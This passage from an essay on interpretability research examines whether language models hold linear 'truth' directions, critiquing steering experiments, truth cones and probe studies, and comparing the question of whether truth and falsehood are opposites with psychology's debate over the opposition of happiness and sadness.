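where *S* is the part of the effect that follows the assigned meaning and *T* is the part that stays with the label. A signal for "correct answer" should give a positive *S* and little *T*. In Qwen2.5-7B, *S* was −0.32 and *T* was −1.09, and in Llama-3.1-8B they were −0.25 and 0.23. The pushes changed the answers in both models, but not by marking an answer as correct.

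This distinction matters for the claim that truth has several dimensions. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) searched for sets of perpendicular directions that all control whether a model answers "Yes" or "No" to a factual statement. They optimized the directions to produce "Yes" when added to the model's activations on a false statement and "No" when removed from its activations on a true one, while leaving replies to unrelated requests almost unchanged. A cone is the set of all mixtures of such directions with no negative weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, directions sampled from cones of up to five dimensions switched 100% of the answers. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 100% with two dimensions to 27% with five.

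Yu and colleagues suggest that the directions correspond to different components of factual reasoning, such as certainty or subject matter. But a cone can exist even if only one direction, *u*, affects the answer. Two directions at 45° on either side of *u* are perpendicular, and a push along either is partly a push along *u*. Similarly, five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with *u*, so every mixture in their cone pushes the answer the same way.

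Removing a direction is a harder test, but the results are suspiciously strong. A model without information about truth should have to guess, but these models answered "No" to nearly every true statement, as they would if they defaulted to "No" when their activations were disturbed. Yu and colleagues found that changing the answers to "True" and "False" made no significant difference, and that models free to use any word sometimes replied "Sí" or "Nein". The directions therefore don't depend on one English word, but they could still represent agreement rather than truth. Statements with "not" and questions such as "Is this false?" would test that.

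They also report that all directions in each cone except the first have almost no overlap with the difference-of-averages direction, and take this as evidence of further structure. The cosines for Gemma-2-9B are a few billionths. Random directions in its 3,584-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.017 in size, so the search procedure probably forced these directions to be perpendicular to the difference-of-averages direction.

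Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a better control in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They shifted the activation just before the last part of a statement, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and compared the effect on the correct ending with the effect on a random ending of the same length. This removes any effect that the shift has on all words. Their truth direction had a standardised effect of 0.44, close to TTPD's 0.41 and well above the 0.16 for a difference of averages. But "Latvia" is also more plausible than a random ending, so a comparison with "Estonia" is needed to show whether the shift favours truth or merely plausibility.

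Failed interventions are also hard to interpret. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), pushing activations either way along a correctness direction had similar effects, and the few answers that changed were mostly borderline. If the model used that direction to represent correctness, reversing the push should have reversed the effect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe identified the truth perfectly, yet small pushes never made one model answer a certain class of questions truthfully. Those pushes were at most 8.6% of the typical length of an activation, so they may have been too weak. Ying and colleagues found that steering had small effects, which were larger when the model was initially more confident, so steering seemed to reinforce knowledge more than correct mistakes.

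### Whether true and false are opposites

A probe trained only on true and false statements has to treat them as opposites, so reversing the sign of a probe for "true" gives a probe for "false". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad avoided this by adding statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which they labelled "neither". They then trained one probe to separate true statements from the rest and another to separate false statements from the rest.

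Across 16 models, the directions for truth and falsehood were not exact opposites. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured this with effective rank, which is 1 if two directions lie on one line and 2 if they are equally long and perpendicular. It was 1.93 for their own method and 1.73 for a more standard classifier. They conclude that models encode truth and falsehood as related concepts but not polar opposites.

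An effective rank of 1.93 sounds like near independence, but the scale is deceptive. For two directions of equal length with cosine *c*, the usual formula first calculates √(1 + |*c*|) and √(1 − |*c*|), then divides each by their sum to get shares *p*₁ and *p*₂. The effective rank is

exp(−*p*₁ ln *p*₁ − *p*₂ ln *p*₂)

By this formula, 1.93 corresponds to a cosine of about −0.5 and 1.73 to about −0.8, so the directions are still substantially opposed.

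The design of the probes could account for the rest. Suppose the average true statement lies at +1 on a line, the average false statement at −1, and the average "neither" statement a distance *k* from the midpoint, perpendicular to the line. With equal numbers of each, a difference-of-averages probe for "true" points along (1.5, −*k*/2), and one for "false" points along (−1.5, −*k*/2). Both point away from the "neither" statements because each probe is built to separate its own class from the other two.

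| Distance *k* | Cosine between the two directions | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 1.75 |
| 1.73 | −0.5 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |

In the third row, the three averages are equally far apart, so any three equally distinct groups would give the reported 1.93, even with no special asymmetry between truth and falsehood. The calculation is only approximate for the study's fitted probes. It may also explain why the study's own method found less opposition than the standard classifier. The study's method also has to exclude the early words of every sentence, such as "the" and "city", which gives the two directions more in common.

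Psychologists have had a similar dispute about mood. Studies often found that happiness and sadness scores correlated much more weakly than the −1 one might expect of opposites, and many researchers came to regard positive and negative feelings as largely independent. In 1993, Green, Goldman and Salovey argued that measurement error had hidden the opposition. After accounting for this error, they estimated a correlation of −0.84 between happiness and sadness in one study.

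*Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* notes that acquiescence weakens negative correlations, so it can hide an opposition just as error can. Russell and Carroll (1999), in *On the bipolarity of positive and negative affect*, point out that exact opposites need not correlate at −1, because the expected correlation depends on the items, the answer format and the period the questions cover. The table shows what happens to two exact opposites under some simple assumptions.

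| Source of distortion | Correlation between happy and sad scores |
|---|---|
| None | −1 |
| Random error, 20% of the variance | −0.80 |
| Random error, 20%, and acquiescence, 10% | −0.60 |
| Each scale covers only its own half of the range | −0.47 |

In the last row, moods follow a bell curve centred on neutral, and anyone who isn't happy scores zero for happiness, however sad they are. Russell and Carroll conclude that, once researchers allow for such effects, there is little evidence that the traditional opposites are independent.

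*On the Dimensional and Hierarchical Structure of Affect* accepts this for happiness and sadness but not for positive and negative activation. Enthusiasm and distress, for instance, differ in pleasantness but are both energetic states, so they are not exact opposites. Their imperfect opposition has a substantive explanation, a second dimension of energy, and the dispute was partly about which feelings to compare.

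Familiarity may have the same effect on truth probes. True and false statements about real cities contain names that appeared in the model's training data, whereas "Staakess" and "Marbate" did not. That difference alone could place the "neither" statements off the line between true and false. Noise could also contribute. By the formula for observed cosines, two exactly opposite directions would show a cosine of −0.5 if each had a cosine of only 0.5 with a fresh estimate of itself. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report small standard errors, but these do not rule out noise, since it would weaken the opposition in every model.

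Imperfect opposition therefore needs a substantive explanation only if it remains after researchers control for these ordinary causes. They could replace the invented cities with real but obscure towns whose country the model cannot name, and add true and false statements about equally obscure towns whose country it can name. If the "neither" statements then moved onto the line between true and false, unfamiliar names would have caused the second dimension. If they stayed off the line, the model would seem to represent a lack of knowledge as something other than a midpoint between true and false.
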